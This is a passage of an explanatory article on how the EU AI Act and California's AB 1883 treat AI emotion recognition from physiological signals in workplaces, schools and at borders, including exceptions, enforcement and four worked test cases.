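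The preamble lists eleven emotions as examples, including anger, excitement and amusement. Stress is not on the list, but the Commission reads "emotion" broadly. Its examples of prohibited uses include detecting "emotional arousal" in students and measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels. A company therefore can't easily avoid the ban by claiming to detect only arousal, even though that claim has the best scientific support.

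Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Software that reports from an EEG headband that a driver is drowsy is therefore not emotion recognition. It becomes emotion recognition if an update makes it report that the driver is frustrated, even though the electrodes and the signals are the same. The legal category depends on the state the software reports, which is awkward when the same signal can have an emotional or a physical cause, as with stress. A supplier might rename its stress score "physical strain". The guidelines reject a similar trick, in which a company calls an emotion an "attitude", and a court would probably reject this one too if managers used the score to judge how workers felt.

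### The ban at work and in education

The Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include vehicles and temporary sites, and applies the prohibition to volunteers and job applicants. The Dutch data protection authority also applies it to people working from home. The prohibition doesn't cover customers, so a call centre may analyse a caller's anger but not the anger of the employee who answers.

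Recital 44 of the preamble gives the reasons for the ban, including the technology's "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These match the evidence on body signals well. The Dutch smartwatch study showed how unreliable a stress score can be, and the Boston fear videos showed how poorly a link between fear and sweating carries over to a new situation. Another reason it gives is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. This applies better to smiles and frowns than to a pulse, since most research on body signals has not compared cultures.

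Recital 44 also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education as a reason for the ban. This reason would still apply even if detectors were perfectly accurate. It helps explain why the Act treats an office differently from a shop, which a customer can leave, but not why the ban leaves out borders, where a traveller has even less power than most employees.

The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which indicates that the device meets EU requirements. Looking for burnout or depression among staff and general monitoring of stress or wellbeing don't qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure the stress or concentration of someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals if a lapse would create a specific danger. The employer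 may not use that data to judge the person's performance.

The guidelines also allow some emotion recognition in training, which the ban itself does not mention. A call centre may use it to train staff if the personnel department doesn't see the results and they can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. By that standard, a police force could probably show officers their own stress readings after a virtual-reality exercise. This would be harder to justify if the instructor who saw the readings also graded the officers.

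It is uncertain whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch authority read the ban as covering both, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks intentions appear to fall outside it. This would matter for software that claimed to use an employee's reactions in meetings to predict that she was about to resign.

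### Emotion recognition elsewhere

Where the ban doesn't apply, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other laws, so the classification does not by itself make a system legal.

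The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the scientific doubts from the Act's preamble almost word for word. The Commission's help site for the Act gives examples of high-risk systems. One is a smartwatch that infers sadness or boredom from heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result. Another is a system that scans the voices, faces and movements of a concert audience for signs of aggression. Neither a system that detects drowsy drivers nor a thermal camera that counts passengers in train seats is high-risk. A railway's passenger-counting system would therefore become high-risk if the railway added software to find frightened or angry passengers.

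The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment did not postpone the workplace ban, which already applied, or most of the transparency rules. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses to combat crime. Until December 2027, a shopping centre that scans its visitors' emotions has few duties under the AI Act beyond telling them, though the GDPR still applies.

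### What regulators have done

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), published about a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The lack of announced action is weak evidence that employers are complying, because a worker may never learn that a camera is scoring her stress.

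In the closest precedent, from 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers in voice recordings. It ordered the bank to stop this analysis and emphasised that employees are in a subordinate position. The authority did not classify the recordings as biometric data, so its reasoning could also apply to a sweat sensor that cannot identify anyone.

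In October 2022, the UK Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis, including analysis of heartbeats and skin moisture. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the technology might not work yet, or ever. The warning relied on general data protection law and did not ban anything. In February 2024, the office issued guidance on biometric recognition and ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint recognition to check staff attendance, though that case concerned identification rather than emotion.

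The Dutch authority asked for views on the workplace ban in October 2024, and EPIC replied with its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). In July 2025 the authority published an assessment of emotion recognition in customer service, wearables and language models. Like the British warning, the assessment was advisory and imposed no penalty. The authority concluded that the technology rests on disputed assumptions and carries serious risks.

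### California's AB 1883

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state, or to collect neural data. The ban also covers public employers, including the state government, cities, school districts and the University of California. The law sets no starting date, so under the state's general rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

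Neural data is information that comes from measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". EEG clearly fits this definition, but sweat and pulse sensors are harder to classify. The autonomic nerves that control sweating and heart rate belong to the peripheral nervous system, but the sensors measure skin conductance and how much light the blood absorbs. An employer could argue that any information about nerves is therefore inferred from nonneural data. A worker could answer that the supplier advertises its wristband as a measure of nervous system activity.

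Whether the readings count as neural data matters most for devices that don't claim to detect emotion. If a wristband produces a stress score, the employer probably breaks the ban on inferring emotional states either way. If it only warns of tiredness, its legality may depend on how the readings are classified. The law doesn't define "emotional state" and, unlike the EU's rules, doesn't explicitly exclude fatigue.

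Earlier versions of the bill went much further. The one that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in April 2026 also restricted face recognition, prohibited inferences from the way people walk and covered independent contractors. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI tools can expose opinions and feelings that workers have chosen not to share, and that the tools can be unreliable and biased. Both can be true because an employer can learn something private from one reading and draw a false conclusion from the next. Oakland Privacy, another supporter, said employers could achieve any legitimate purpose by other methods, and welcomed protection for public employees and for staff of companies too small to fall under California's consumer privacy law.

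Business groups objected that the bill would block tools for identifying thieves and for detecting shouting or calls for help. Local governments feared that courts would apply it to ordinary security cameras and identity badges. Much of this criticism concerned a rule against identifying workers engaged in legally protected activities, such as union organising. The legislature later removed that rule, but the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) still described the bill that passed as "severely restraining" productivity monitoring and worksite access control. The final law affects such tools only if they use AI to infer emotional states or collect neural data.

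The objection about safety is stronger, because the final wording is ambiguous. The law does not prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may use any tool for safety, including one that records brain activity. It could also mean that they may use a tool for safety or any other purpose only if it doesn't do what the ban prohibits.

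HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the law permits surveillance tools used to ensure safety. A good argument for that reading is that the safety clause would otherwise permit only what the ban doesn't cover. The April version allowed safety tools only if they made none of the prohibited inferences, and the legislature dropped that condition, which also supports the reading. But the official summary of a later draft listed safety as an exemption and the summary of the final law doesn't, which counts against it.

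A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products or services for defence, space and national security. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so an aircraft manufacturer can't rely on this exemption to monitor the mood of its office staff.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If an employer scored the stress of 200 employees for a five-day week, the maximum penalty would be $500 if the whole system counted as one violation, $100,000 if there was one violation per employee, and $500,000 if there was one per employee per day. The commissioner and prosecutors can also ask a court to order the employer to stop, and can seek punitive damages.

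Workers probably can't sue on their own. California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* notes that Senate amendments removed that right, although the Farm Bureau still listed the right in September. The final text is somewhat confusing because one sentence still mentions an employee recovering a penalty.

### Four test cases

The table applies both laws to four uses of body signals. The answers assume that each system uses AI.

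| Use | EU AI Act | AB 1883, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera that scores stress in an office | Illegal | Illegal |
| Fatigue sensor in a lorry | Legal | Probably legal if it watches the eyes; unclear if it records EEG |
| Stress wristband in a voluntary wellness scheme | Illegal if the employer sees the scores; unclear if only the worker does | Probably illegal if the employer sees the scores; unclear if only the worker does |
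| Emotion or lie detection at a border | High-risk, if other laws permit it | Outside the law, which protects only employees |

An employer might try to make the office camera legal by reporting only each team's average stress. This probably wouldn't work in the EU. The concert system in the Commission's examples also reports the mood of a group, but it counts as emotion recognition because it first assesses individuals. A camera that calculated each worker's stress and then averaged the results would also assess individuals first.

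A very simple program may be a better way around both laws. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and California's definition requires a system that can "infer" how to generate its outputs. Leila's wristband marked an hour as stressed if her heart rate was more than 10 beats per minute above her average. If a programmer chose that rule and the device learned nothing from data, it might not count as AI. The employer would then avoid the ban by using a cruder detector, though the GDPR would still apply in the EU.

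The AI Act's emotion rules allow a fatigue sensor in a lorry because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. For the same reason, the Commission's limits on reusing emotion data for appraisals don't apply to the sensor. Drivers would have to rely on the GDPR, or on the Act's separate high-risk rules for systems that evaluate workers.

In California, the type of sensor could determine whether a system is legal. A camera that detects closing eyelids collects no neural data and probably infers no emotional state. An EEG band collects neural data by definition, so its legality may depend entirely on how courts read the safety clause. A haulage company could avoid that uncertainty by choosing the camera.

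Neither law has an exception for workers who agree to monitoring. This makes sense because an employee may join a "voluntary" wellness scheme for fear of seeming uncooperative. The Commission states that wellbeing does not count as a medical reason.

The answer is less clear if the employer pays for the wristband but only the worker can see the scores. The Commission's call-centre example suggests that emotion recognition may be acceptable when it has no effect on the working relationship. But that example concerns training, and the Commission separately rejects devices that measure anxiety at work in its guidelines. In California, the answer depends on whether an employer who receives no data "uses" the tool "on employees". A worker who buys her own smartwatch and keeps the data to herself is in a much safer position under both laws.

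The workplace ban doesn't protect travellers at the border. In *Migration, asylum and border control management*, the European Commission describes a system that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses during an interview and gives the border guard an indicator of credibility. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, in the same category as polygraphs. A thermal camera presented as a lie detector would fit that category too. The guard could use it only if EU or national law allowed it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply until December 2027.

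A system that looked for "malintent", as the American FAST programme did, might also breach the Act's ban on AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act allows AI to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, but a fast pulse is not such a fact. However, the guidelines allow AI to help identify suspicious behaviour in a crowd if a person reviews the result, and a border authority could claim to be doing something similar. No court appears to have decided whether a bodily reaction counts as suspicious behaviour.

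### Does a safety system have to work?

The EU's exception covers systems "intended" for medical or safety reasons and doesn't mention accuracy. Read literally, it could protect an employer who sincerely hoped to prevent accidents, even if the device detected nothing.

The Commission's guidelines make that reading difficult to defend. They require the use to be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. A device that can't detect danger isn't necessary for preventing it. If longer breaks would prevent as many accidents as a stress monitor, the employer should offer longer breaks. The guidelines also suggest, but don't require, obtaining a written expert opinion on the specific use beforehand, and they don't specify what evidence the expert should have. An expert could truthfully write that stress raises skin conductance without showing that the employer's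 alarms usually indicate stress.

A CE mark on a medical device provides more assurance, but only for the device's approved purpose. Evidence that a wristband measures the pulse correctly doesn't show that it can recognise a panic attack.

From December 2027, makers of high-risk systems will also have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum percentage. A maker could report the 93% accuracy from the Bosch stress experiment, in which only the stressed participants gave a speech. Whether that would satisfy a regulator may depend on technical standards, many of which are still being prepared.

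The Act excludes fatigue from its definition of emotion recognition, so fatigue sensors do not have to meet these requirements for emotion recognition systems. The emotion rules therefore do not require evidence that a device meant to stop a lorry driver from falling asleep works, although other rules on vehicles, machinery or employment may require it.

California's law is even vaguer. "To ensure safety" could mean that a tool must actually make people safer, or only that the employer uses it for that purpose. The law doesn't require a test, an expert opinion or a search for less intrusive methods. An employer that wanted to satisfy the stricter reading could run a controlled trial in its own vehicles.
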